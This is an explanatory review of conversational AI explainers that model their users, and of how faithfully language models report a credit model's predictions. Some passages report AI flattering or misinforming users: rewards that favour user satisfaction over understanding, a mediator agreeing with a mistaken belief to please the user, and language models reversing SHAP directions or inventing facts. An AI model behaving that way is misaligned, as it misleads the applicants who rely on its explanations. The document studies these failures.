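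Bayes' rule also shows the problem with starting from a strong stereotype. A bank knows its customers' occupations, so its mediator might start at 0.80 for an accountant and 0.10 for a cleaner. If the accountant then gets the prediction wrong and the cleaner gets it right, the estimates move to 0.35 and 0.29 respectively. The mediator would still rate the accountant as more likely to understand, even though only the cleaner answered correctly. Starting everybody near the middle avoids this but takes an extra question or two. Asking users about their own expertise, as EDGE does, is also safer than guessing it from their job or age, though people can misjudge themselves.

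### X-ToM's graph of what the user has grasped

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a model of the user to help explain an AI's predictions. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. The AI is a vision program that finds a person's body parts in a photograph and works out the person's pose and action.

X-ToM keeps three graphs whose nodes are body parts and whose links are the spatial relations between them. The first holds the vision program's interpretation of the photograph. The second, the user model, estimates what the user has understood of the photograph so far. The third represents the user's mental model of the vision program, which X-ToM estimates from a test at the end.

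The user model develops during a game:

1. The user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running.
2. The user picks a question from a list, such as where the left arm is.
3. X-ToM updates the user graph, which is empty at the start.
4. It answers by sharpening a circular "bubble" of the photograph. It chooses the bubble's size and sharpness, the body part, and how the bubble relates to earlier ones. It also chooses which of three routes to illustrate. The vision program can detect an arm from the image of the arm itself, from its smaller parts, or from the larger body part to which it belongs.
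5. The user attempts the task and rates their confidence and satisfaction. The game continues with another question.

The update in step 3 is another use of Bayes' rule:

P(graph | history, question, task) ∝ P(question | history, graph, task) × P(history | graph, task) × P(graph, task)

The last term treats all graphs as equally likely beforehand. X-ToM estimates the other two from how often each question and each sequence of bubbles occurred in earlier games. It can therefore use people's questions as evidence of what they know. This would be useful for a credit mediator because it wouldn't have to interrupt the applicant. An applicant who asks "Would closing all my loans get me to 50?" is more likely to think that fewer loans always help.

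X-ToM learned which bubble to choose by playing with about 2,400 crowdworkers and receiving a reward at each turn. With *i* for the turn and *C* for the cost of the bubbles shown so far, the reward is

r = (1/i) × exp( success × confidence × satisfaction / C )

Success is 1 if the user solves the task and −1 if not, and the two ratings run from 1 to 5. Multiplying by success is useful because it produces a very low reward when a user is confident, satisfied and wrong. But among users who succeed, explanations that please them get higher rewards. With a cost of 10 and a confidence of 3, raising satisfaction from 2 to 5 multiplies the reward by about 2.5, even if the user learns nothing more. Because success means recognising the photograph, a bubble can also get a high reward without teaching the user anything about the vision program.

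To test the user model, Akula and colleagues trained a version of X-ToM without the user graph and played 500 new games with each version. They also had three graduate students choose bubbles for another 100 games.

| Who chose the bubbles | Tasks solved | Average number of bubbles | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| X-ToM without the user graph | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
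| Graduate students | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

The user graph made explanations much shorter but had little effect on how often people solved the task. The students needed even fewer bubbles and did about as well. Their reward must have been lower because of the size and sharpness of their bubbles or because users gave lower ratings.

A separate trial measured whether people understood the vision program. Akula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 psychology students to use X-ToM, see only the program's answers, or see the answers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a result. The students then predicted what the program would detect in new photographs. The X-ToM group was significantly better at predicting both the program's successes and its failures. Students who saw saliency maps did no better than those who saw only the answers.

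This result does not show that modelling users improved their mental model of the program, because the X-ToM group also had a dialogue and saw how the program used larger and smaller body parts, and the other groups had neither. The 500-game comparison isolated the user graph but did not test understanding of the program.

The trial supports asking people for predictions instead of asking how they feel. The X-ToM group predicted the program's behavior much better than the other groups did. It also rated the explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed, but its ratings for confidence and understandability were not significantly different from the other groups'. A mediator that relied on users' own reports would have missed much of what they had learned.

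### CX-ToM and the choice of comparison

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later used a user model to choose between counterfactual explanations of an image classifier. These counterfactuals name visible features. For instance, the classifier would label a certain goat as a sheep if the image gained wool and lost the beard and horns. The experiment covered 80 classes, so each label had 79 alternatives, too many for anyone to go through.

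The most useful alternative to compare a prediction with depends on what the user already believes. If a classifier labels a photograph "woman" and the user trusts it to recognise people but doubts that it can tell women from men, the best comparison is with "man". If the user doubts that it can recognise people at all, a comparison with "deer" is more useful. In the applicant's case, somebody who already accepts that loans matter could see how the number of loans affects the score, while somebody who blames missed payments should first see that these make no difference.

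CX-ToM learned to choose comparisons from conversations with 15 people. After each explanation, it asked the user which features mattered to the classifier. The reward was positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, and shorter dialogues earned more. This is a better training signal than X-ToM's because the user has to learn something about the classifier to produce the reward.

CX-ToM's user model is limited, however. At each turn, its choice of explanation depends on which classes the user has already selected. Akula and colleagues describe the problem as learning which explanations users find helpful, and say they were not trying to capture the true state of a human mind. CX-ToM may therefore have learned something closer to a good order of comparisons for most people than an estimate of one person's beliefs.

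The evaluation is still the most direct test of whether such a model improves understanding. Participants studied the classifier's labels for 25 images, and each group saw a different type of explanation. They then predicted the classifier's labels for eight new images without help. Akula and colleagues call the score "justified trust".

| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
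| Best of the existing methods | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| Feature counterfactuals without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Feature counterfactuals with the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the type of explanation. Among non-experts, scores were about 48 points higher with counterfactuals alone than with no explanation, and the user model added another 3. Experts gained 4 points from the user model.

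Even these small gains are uncertain. Each group had 12 non-experts or five experts, and each person made eight predictions, so a group made 96 or 40. If every prediction counted equally, the user model's advantage would be about three answers among the non-experts and fewer than two among the experts. Akula and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.1 points for these scores. That is surprisingly narrow if they measure the spread between people, because a single answer changes a person's score by 12.5 points.

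### Partner models that track traits

*SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) instead plans each explanation during the conversation. It infers the listener's understanding and other traits from their feedback and stores them in a "partner model" (a user model). To choose the next move, it simulates many possible continuations of the conversation and picks the move that leads to the best results. When the partner model changes, SNAPE has to plan again because the likely effects of each move also change. Its first tests used simulated users.

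SNAPE used fixed categories for the user's traits, such as a high or low level, which hid how uncertain they were. Its 2025 successor, SNAPE-PM, replaces them with probabilities. The successor explains the rules of Quarto, a board game, so it does not explain an AI's predictions either. Its partner model has two parts. One is a graph of facts about the game, each with a level of understanding that rises after positive feedback and falls after negative feedback. The other is a network of probabilities for four traits:

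| Trait | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | What the user knew beforehand | Share of the program's statements that get positive feedback |
| Cognitive load | How much of their working memory the task takes up | Length and complexity of what they say |
| Attentiveness | Whether they are following | Brief signals such as "mm-hm" |
| Cooperativeness | Whether they will say if they are lost | Questions and comments of their own |

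For expertise, the network combines two probabilities at every turn after the opening one:

P(Eₜ | Eₜ₋₁) × P(posₜ | Eₜ)

Here *E*ₜ is the user's expertise at turn *t*, and *pos*ₜ records whether their feedback was positive. The first factor lets the estimate change gradually from one turn to the next, and the second adjusts it to reflect what the user has just done.

Traits are worth tracking because they change the meaning of the same reply. Suppose the applicant says nothing after an explanation, and the mediator's estimate that they understand is again 0.40. A cooperative user might stay silent with probability 0.90 after understanding and only 0.30 after getting lost, since they would normally speak up. Their silence raises the estimate to 0.67. For an uncooperative user, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.85, and silence leaves the estimate almost unchanged at 0.41. (These numbers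 are also invented.)

The evidence for the traits is weaker than the mathematics might suggest. Robrecht and colleagues found no relation between negative feedback and expertise. They link positive feedback to expertise because participants in earlier studies who rated themselves as more expert gave more of it. But a polite beginner also gives a lot of positive feedback, so SNAPE-PM could take that person for an expert and give a deeper explanation. The beginner might greet this with more polite agreement, which would strengthen the mistaken estimate. Asking the user a test question would end this cycle.

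Inferring cognitive load from language carries a similar risk. The measures are word count, vocabulary variety, and an index based on sentence and word length. Somebody writing in a second language or typing on a phone may get misleading scores on all of them. A mediator that simplified its explanations because of those scores would be stereotyping the applicant by how they write, even if nobody had entered a stereotype by hand.

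Robrecht and colleagues tested SNAPE-PM with five simulated users, including some whose feedback changed during the conversation. The program developed a distinct strategy for each one. This confirms that it reacts to feedback, but tests with simulated users cannot establish whether its reactions help a person understand. Robrecht and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the original type of adaptive planning improved users' understanding, but that study did not include the four-trait model of 2025.

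### Language models that read the conversation

Robrecht and colleagues illustrate their language measurements with several sentences, including one from a German speaker who was learning a game. The speaker said they had not understood earlier because they thought there were only long pieces and short ones. The sentence has 26 words, many of them repeated, and the word count is evidence about cognitive load. The content is more revealing than the measurements because the speaker describes a specific false belief. EDGE, X-ToM and SNAPE-PM would each need a way to represent that belief built in beforehand, while a language model can take it directly from the conversation.

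*Conversational Explanations* introduces a system called EMCEE and describes training a model that handles text and images to answer free-form questions about explanations of image classifiers. EMCEE's prompt gives the purpose of the conversation and describes the prediction task, the classifier and the explanation method. It can also include sample conversations. It does not describe the user, so any adaptation to them has to come from what they say.

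The researchers divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, another talked to LLaVA-1.5, the model from which EMCEE was developed, and the control group read about the explanations on their own. The EMCEE group's comprehension improved the most. But unlike LLaVA-1.5, EMCEE was trained on synthetic conversations filtered to remove suspected errors, and annotators found its answers more accurate. That accuracy could explain its advantage even if it treated every user alike.

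Other research on language models has the same gap. Robrecht and colleagues point out that a study of GPT-4's ability to adapt explanations to particular groups of users does not clarify how a system would work out which group a user belongs to. In another study, students found a language model's explanations of computer code useful, but the study did not establish how the model should choose the right type of explanation for each student. Recommendation systems often use the user's profile to decide what to recommend, and the language model then explains that recommendation without adapting the explanation to the user.

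A fair test of adaptation would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of good writing. Researchers could give one group of applicants replies that a language model had tailored to them, and another group replies tailored to somebody else with the same score. Both groups' explanations would be equally fluent and accurate, so if the groups then predicted the credit model equally well, the tailoring would have made no difference. The same design would improve on the evaluation of CX-ToM by showing whether its choices suited individual people or were good choices for everyone.

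Developers can also make the user model explicit. After each turn, the language model could write a short note on what the applicant knows, wants and misunderstands, and receive that note when it writes the next reply. The applicant could also read the note and correct it. If the note included "knows that payments do not affect the score", an applicant who thought otherwise could object before the mediator built on the mistake. The language model might ignore the note, so a good reply is not guaranteed, but developers could check the note against the applicant's answers.

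Better knowledge of the user also makes it easier to please them without informing them. Suppose the note records that the applicant blames missed payments and is getting frustrated. The mediator could respond by gently demonstrating that payments made no difference, or by agreeing that paying on time is important. Agreeing would probably earn the higher satisfaction rating. A mediator should therefore use the user model only to choose and word findings, which should come from the explanation methods. Like CX-ToM's developers, its developers should also reward it for users' correct predictions rather than for their approval.

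A user model is worth keeping after the conversation ends. When Akula and colleagues had eight people return to X-ToM for repeated sessions, the participants got significantly better at predicting the vision program only after about three to five sessions. Without a saved model, a mediator would have to start from scratch each time an applicant returned. But a record of what a customer does not understand about debt is sensitive, and a lender could use it to sell them an expensive loan. An applicant who suspected this might pretend to understand, which would also make the estimate less accurate. The bank should keep the user model out of its lending and marketing systems, tell applicants what it contains, and let them delete it.

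## Detecting and correcting a misread explanation

An accurate explanation can still leave the applicant with a false idea of the model. In the bank's two-feature model, income contributed −12 to the score of 31, and the applicant concludes that earning more would raise the score. The −12 does not establish this. It compares the applicant's income with a typical customer's and averages over the two orders in which the features could switch. A second model can produce the same attributions and respond to a higher income in the opposite way:

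| Income | Payment record | Bank's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical | typical | 50 | 50 |
| applicant's | typical | 40 | 20 |
| typical | applicant's | 45 | 25 |
| applicant's | applicant's | 31 | 31 |

Both models give −12 for income and −7 for the payment record. Suppose the applicant earns less than the typical customer. Raising their income to the typical level, with the payment record unchanged, increases the score from 31 to 45 in the bank's model but lowers it to 25 in the second. The second model is odd because it gives a lower score for one poor value than for two, but it is consistent with the attributions. The applicant's conclusion happens to be true of the bank's model, but confirming this requires running the model again.

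*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The result covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for reading these attributions can reliably beat random guessing about whether raising a feature will raise the output. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard datasets, and recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead.

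An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret, because a model can still respond strongly to that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Similarly, the applicant's 0 for payments would not have been enough to tell whether payments mattered without the rerun with a perfect record.

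### Easy explanations and confident mistakes

People make this kind of mistake with many types of explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. Each person judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer, and the explanation settled only one of them. For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance to the model does not show whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk.

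Participants found it easiest to extract the correct information from charts of feature importance and from plots of how two features affect one prediction, but they also over-interpreted these two the most. Counterfactuals and diagrams or equations of the whole model were harder to understand but misled fewer people. The study used models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so the errors came from how people read the explanations.

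Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were also more confident than those who recognised that the explanation gave too little information to decide. This is partly to be expected, since people who are unsure may also choose "cannot infer". Even so, an applicant who has misread the −12 will probably sound certain, so a mediator that waits for signs of confusion is likely to miss the mistake.

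### Interviews about leaky explanations

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out how these mistakes arise. Participants studied the three types of explanation one at a time, tried to use each to answer the applicant's four questions, and explained their reasoning after every answer.

They usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it did not, they rarely noticed, and filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked:

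| Explanation | What people tried to infer | People, out of nine | Their assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Effect of raising a value | 4 | The sign and size of the number show what a change would do |
| Attribution | How to reach 50 | 3 | The signs show which way to change each value |
| Counterfactual | Biggest influences on the score | 7 | Features in the smallest change matter most |
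| Counterfactual | Effect of a present value | 4 | A value that has to rise must have lowered the score |
| Counterfactual | Effect of raising a value | 1 | Further changes keep having the same effect |
| ICE curves | Biggest influences on the score | 9 | The steepest or most striking curve matters most |
| ICE curves | Effect of a present value | 6 | The position on the curve shows it |
| ICE curves | Effects for other applicants | 9 | Everybody has the same curves |

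One participant reasoned about three negative attributions exactly as the applicant does: "so their values were low and we need to increase them". A steep curve does not guarantee a large attribution, though that belief is just as tempting. If SHAP compares an applicant with one typical customer and both have the same number of loans, the number of loans gets an attribution of 0, however steep its curve is.

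Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after the "leaky abstractions" of software engineering. An abstraction hides details so that people can use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when they need those details. An attribution hides the comparison with other customers. Whether it leaks depends partly on the question, because an applicant can ignore that comparison when asking what lowered the score but needs to know about it when asking what a higher income would do.

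The interviewees next saw all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained the answers to all four questions. Many kept relying on the explanation they found most intuitive. One, who had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attributions seemed to agree and took this as proof that the curves could rank features. Another found the attributions confusing and ignored them.

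Finally, participants questioned a mediator that chose a suitable explanation for each question but did not comment on the explanation they had been reading. This made the right information easier to find, but several misunderstandings remained. One participant read the attributions and still thought the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves could not rank features and insisted on using them anyway.

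Nine interviews can show how people reason, but they are too few to show how common each mistake is. The procedure may also have encouraged guessing, because the interviewers asked participants to answer every question from the explanation in front of them. Participants had defended their interpretations twice before they reached the mediator, which may have made those interpretations harder to give up. An applicant who started with the mediator might have fewer fixed beliefs to correct.

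### Refuting the inference

Correct information might not be enough on its own. According to *Debunking myths in medical education*, learners also have to reorganise what they know, which includes examining their mistaken ideas and contrasting them with the correct explanation. A refutation text can prompt this by stating a common misconception, saying that it is wrong, and then explaining the accepted view.

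*Changing Pre-Service Teachers’ Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* reports that refutation texts usually change misconceptions more effectively than texts that only give the correct account. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* notes that a smaller number of studies found no difference, possibly because of how researchers wrote the texts and measured the results. The best refutation texts state explicitly that the old idea is false and the new one is true, and give enough evidence for the new one. Xuan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people corrected their misconceptions more often when the refutation included an explanation.

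A mediator could refute the applicant's inference by saying, "The −12 comes from comparing your income with a typical customer's, so it does not show that a higher income would raise your score. To test that, I ran the model again with a typical income and your current payment record, and it returned 45."

The mediator needs to word its correction carefully because the applicant has reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. If the mediator stopped after the opening sentence, the applicant might think that a higher income would not help. Science teachers rarely have this difficulty when refuting a false belief about physics.

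### How the Explanation Navigator works

The Explanation Navigator keeps one explanation on the screen and treats each question as possible evidence of how the user is reading it. Suppose the applicant is looking at the attributions and asks, "How much would a higher income help?" The system responds in four steps:

1. It identifies what the applicant wants to know, which is the effect of raising income.
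2. It checks whether the attributions can provide this. They cannot.
3. It says so, and gives the property of attributions that makes the inference invalid.
4. It presents an explanation that does answer the question, here the ICE curve for income, and says why this one is suitable.

If the explanation on the screen already contains the answer, the system skips steps 3 and 4 and answers from it. It also leaves out limitations unrelated to the question, because a full list would be long and the user would have to work out which ones mattered. The original explanation stays visible so the user can compare it with the system's answer.

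For step 2, the developers wrote a knowledge base that gives each explanation method's purpose, its mechanism and its boundaries. The entries for the two methods in the experiment amount to this:

| | Feature attribution | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which facts pushed this applicant's score up or down, and by how much | How this applicant's score changes as one fact changes |
| Mechanism | Compares the applicant with an average applicant | Varies one fact and keeps the others fixed |
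| Boundaries | Does not predict the effect of a change, or rank facts for all applicants | Does not rank facts by their effect on the present score |

The boundaries include a list of misreadings from the interviews. The list resembles the catalogue of common errors in tutoring software, but most of its entries concern the explanation methods rather than the credit model, so a bank that retrained its model could keep most of them.

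The system's language model, GPT-5.1, compares the question with the knowledge base and writes the reply. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 of the 1,251 questions that people asked the full system and found that it had chosen the right tool for 83. This figure covers only tool choice, not how often the system correctly judged whether a question was out of scope. A wrong judgement in step 2 could persuade an applicant to abandon a correct reading.

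An out-of-scope question also doesn't prove that the user has misunderstood anything. An applicant who asks about a higher income may have finished with the attributions and moved on. Correcting a belief they never held would waste a little of their time, which is probably acceptable if the correction is short. A more serious gap is that the system can't detect the error when an applicant misreads the −12 and closes the window without asking anything.

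### Trying another explanation after a failure

Older programs focused on misunderstandings that users noticed themselves. *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* (Moore and Paris, 1993) describes a program that recommends improvements to computer code. For each part of an explanation, the program records the intended effect on the user, the strategy it used, the alternatives it did not try, and anything it assumed the user knew.

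In one example, the program advises replacing one command with another because the new command works on any "generalized variable", and it defines the term. The user then asks what a generalized variable is. The program finds in its record that it has already given a definition, concludes that the definition failed, and gives two examples instead. If the user does not see why they should make the replacement, the program can stop comparing the commands and set out the reasoning that led to the advice.

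Moore and Paris based this on conversations such as one in which a teacher defined a programming term and, when the student asked what it meant, switched to a worked example with numbers. A program that stored only its sentences could avoid repeating them but could not identify the purpose each sentence had failed to achieve. Moore and Paris support their case with worked examples and do not report testing whether users understood more.

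Moore and Paris's program starts to recover from a failed explanation only when the user asks again or says that something is unclear. They considered it inappropriate for a program that gives advice to test users' understanding and elaborate without being asked. But the applicant who misreads the −12 has no reason to ask, because he doesn't notice a problem. The Explanation Navigator helps in some of these cases, because the applicant only has to ask a question that reveals the misreading.

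The two approaches would work well together. An applicant told that the −12 does not predict the effect of a change might reply, "But my income counted against me, so more must be better." A mediator with a record like Moore and Paris's would detect that its statement about scope had failed. It could then show the second model rather than reword the statement. In that model, income also contributes −12, but raising it lowers the score.

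### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either attributions or ICE curves. Within each type, the researchers randomly gave people the explanation with only a brief note about what it communicates, a chat that stated the explanation's scope when necessary (steps 1 to 3), or the full system. This made six groups of 51 to 54 people.

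Participants first studied the explanations of two sample applicants, and the chat groups had to ask several questions about each. The researchers then removed the chat and tested everybody on explanations of two new applicants. The test had ten questions, each with the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of them.

| What people received | Attributions: answerable questions | Attributions: unanswerable questions | ICE curves: unanswerable questions |
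|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that stated the scope | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who saw only the explanation did very badly on the unanswerable questions. Judging from the sample questions about attributions, ticking options at random would have got about 28 per cent right. The full system more than doubled the score for attributions and more than tripled it for ICE curves, but people who used it still got over a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

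People must have become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If the chat had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, about 52 per cent of those who would otherwise have read the attributions normally would have had to choose it every time to raise the score from 28.7 to 65.7 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions would then have fallen from 67.6 to about 33 per cent, but it rose to 80.4 per cent.

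The evidence for ICE curves is less complete. The full system raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 points, which again rules out indiscriminate use of "cannot tell". The chat that only stated the scope may have lowered accuracy on these questions slightly, from about 76 per cent with the explanation alone to 72 per cent, as calculated from the overall accuracies. That drop would fit some overuse of "cannot tell".

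However, the paper's overall accuracies are not reliable enough for that calculation. For attributions, it reports 49.3 per cent with the explanation only and 76.0 per cent with the full system, but averaging its separate accuracies over four answerable and six unanswerable questions should give 44.3 and 71.6 per cent. The separate accuracies are the better guide, though the full system is about 27 points ahead either way.

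### What else could have produced the improvement

The chat groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with about 10 for the others, and had more practice at the skill being tested. All participants read that they would have to judge whether the explanation gave enough information, but only the chat groups had the goal of finding out what it "can or cannot provide". Their instructions suggested questions to ask, including whether a better payment rate would increase the applicant's score, which closely resembles a test question. Some chat participants may have memorised which kinds of question to reject without understanding why.

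The comparison between the two chats avoids most of these problems. Both groups received the same instructions, spent nearly the same time on the study, and asked 11 or 12 questions on average. Users of the full system still did better on unanswerable questions, by 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 for ICE curves. This is good evidence that people learn the limits of one explanation more easily when they also see another that answers their question. Users also rated the full system as more helpful. Those who only heard about the limits of attributions found the explanation less detailed than people who had no chat did.

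It is less clear whether the mediator has to mention the original explanation's limits. The experiment had no group whose chat gave the right explanation without mentioning them, as an ordinary question-answering mediator would. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because such a mediator had not reliably corrected people in the interviews, but those interviews involved nine people who had already spent two rounds with the explanations. Including it as a fourth group would show how much the refutation adds to a good answer.

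The experiment also did not measure what participants believed before they used the chat, so the full system may have prevented more misreadings than it corrected. The interviewees, by contrast, had already formed their misreadings. To test correction, researchers could also ask the unanswerable questions before the chat and follow only the people who got them wrong.

The benefit might not last, since participants took the test straight after the chat. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an experiment in which refutation texts corrected working teachers' misconceptions about education, but all the effects disappeared within a month. The texts also did not change teachers' intentions to use methods based on those misconceptions. Similarly, an applicant might correctly answer "cannot tell" in a test and still plan their finances as if the −12 were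 a promise. When the applicant returns with a new score, the mediator should check how they read the new attributions before assuming the earlier correction has lasted.

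## Whether what the mediator says is true of the model

A mediator has to be right about the credit model before it corrects anyone's reading of a score. Its statements can be false because the explanation method's output does not reflect what the model does, or because the mediator misstates a correct result.

The applicant's on-time payment rate, which the six-feature model does not use, can illustrate both. Marginal SHAP gives it an attribution of 0, but conditional SHAP might return −4. With either number, the mediator can report the output correctly or get it wrong:

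| Attribution for payments | The mediator's reply | Output true of the model? | Reply matches the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Your payment record made no difference." | yes | yes |
| 0 | "Missed payments lowered your score." | yes | no |
| −4 | "Your payment record took 4 points off." | no | yes |
| −4 | "Your payment record made no difference." | no | no |

The reply "Your payment record took 4 points off" reports the −4 exactly, so it would pass any test that compares the mediator's words with the method's output, but it would still mislead the applicant. The reply in the bottom row is true of the model only because two mistakes cancel out.

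Nguyen and colleagues call the match between the mediator's words and the tool's output "response-to-tool faithfulness". They warn that a reply can be faithful in this sense even when the output is incomplete or misleading. Developers can test this faithfulness by comparing the reply with the output, but they have to run the model to test the output itself. In this example, a single run with a perfect payment record would expose the −4.

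### What the error rates mean over a conversation

Nguyen and colleagues measured SimXAI's response-to-tool faithfulness by writing the correct function output for each test question by hand. They judged whether SimXAI's reply preserved that output without adding unsupported claims. The replies did so for 93.6 per cent of the questions about a sentiment model and 91.5 per cent about a heart-rate model. Both sets of questions were small, so either rate could be off by several percentage points.

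An applicant may ask ten questions in one conversation. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten replies are faithful is

0.936¹⁰ = 0.52 or 0.915¹⁰ = 0.41

About half of such conversations would contain at least one reply that misstates the output. The calculation also assumes that SimXAI ran the right function every time. If we include its accuracies of 92.5 and 96 per cent at choosing functions in long dialogues, the chance that a single reply is correct falls to about 87 or 88 per cent, and the chance that ten in a row are correct falls to 24 or 27 per cent.

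Errors are probably not independent, however, because some questions and some records are harder to describe than others. Suppose SimXAI gives false replies half the time to 17 per cent of applicants and never to the others. The overall error rate is still 8.5 per cent, but 83 per cent of applicants now get ten faithful replies, and the rest get about five false ones each. A bank therefore needs to know which applicants receive the errors as well as how many there are.

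Human checking is slow, so Nguyen and colleagues also had a small language model judge the replies. It agreed with the human annotator about 90 per cent of the time, which they consider promising. But a judge that approved every reply would have agreed 93.6 and 91.5 per cent of the time, because nearly all the replies were faithful. If eight of 100 replies are unfaithful, a judge that misses all eight and wrongly flags two faithful ones agrees with the human on 90, and so does a judge that catches all eight and wrongly flags ten faithful ones, though only the second would protect the applicant. To tell such judges apart, researchers need to report how many of the unfaithful replies the judge caught.

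### Templates, rewording and free invention

A mediator can fill in templates, as TalkToModel does, or have a language model put the computed results into words, as SimXAI does. It can also have a language model write an explanation from only the applicant's record and the score.

Templates stay closest to the output. A language model writing unaided has no output to match, so whatever it gets right about the model comes from its general ideas about lending, which are a poor guide. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared how features affected the classification of financial records by language models and by LightGBM, a conventional prediction program. The features moved both sets of predictions in the same direction only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. A language model that explained the bank's model by its own sense of what matters might do little better.

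Rewording falls between the two. In 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared it with templates inside real conversations. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study of a mediator for credit and diabetes predictions, and had a language model write an alternative to each template reply. Nine experts and eleven lay people rated the replies from 1 to 5:

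| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay people: template | Lay people: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factual correctness, all replies | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Factual correctness, counterfactual replies | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |

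Experts and lay people both found the language model's replies more useful and more plausible. The experts also found them less accurate, especially when the replies described SHAP values. For lay people, none of the differences in factual correctness was statistically significant.

The correctness ratings are not very reliable. Even among the three experts who agreed most, agreement on correctness was only 0.02, where 0 is chance. There were also only five SHAP replies, and some participants could not see the accompanying charts. Still, the SHAP replies had an identifiable fault. The mediator's charts used positive bars for a good outcome, and the prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes read the colours in a more usual way and reversed the meaning.

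The language model sometimes added assumptions to counterfactuals or failed to preserve a condition. If the mediator tells the applicant the part of the counterfactual about loans but leaves out credit use, the applicant may close two loans and get a score of 42, not 50.

### How language models misreport SHAP values

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) give the most detailed count of such errors. They took 400 people for whom a prediction model had given an unfavourable result about credit, work or education, and had five language models each explain every result in prose. The prompt included the three largest SHAP values with their signs, the person's record and a description of what SHAP values mean, which was all the information needed for a correct answer. Van den Bulck and colleagues then checked whether each narrative gave the right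 feature values, direction of influence and order of importance.

| Language model | Values | Directions | Order | Directions, credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

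All five models copied numbers easily, but the small ones had much more trouble reporting which way a feature pushed the prediction, even though the prompt included the sign. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would report every direction correctly in 94 per cent of credit narratives with three features, and GPT-4o mini would do so in 22 per cent.

When a mediator got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, 86 per cent of the time it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the German credit data, the prediction model often counted three odd-sounding facts in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 to 94 per cent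 of cases.

Some of the mistakes seem to happen because the language models have to give a reason for the prediction. For a third of the students in the study, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing, even though the model had flagged the student as at risk. In these cases, two of the language models described strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

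These errors affected women more than men. A prediction model for Saudi employees counted one to five years of experience as favourable, and GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini correctly said whether the most important feature was favourable or unfavourable for only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not fix this, because the error depends on the experience entry.

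The two most expensive language models showed no significant differences in faithfulness between groups, so choosing a better model solves much but not all of the problem. When the prompt disclosed applicants' race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often told non-white law-school applicants that their race had played no part. The statement was true, but it used up part of a 250-word limit. Those applicants' narratives mentioned an average of 14.7 per cent of the less important features, compared with 28.0 per cent when the prompt left race out.

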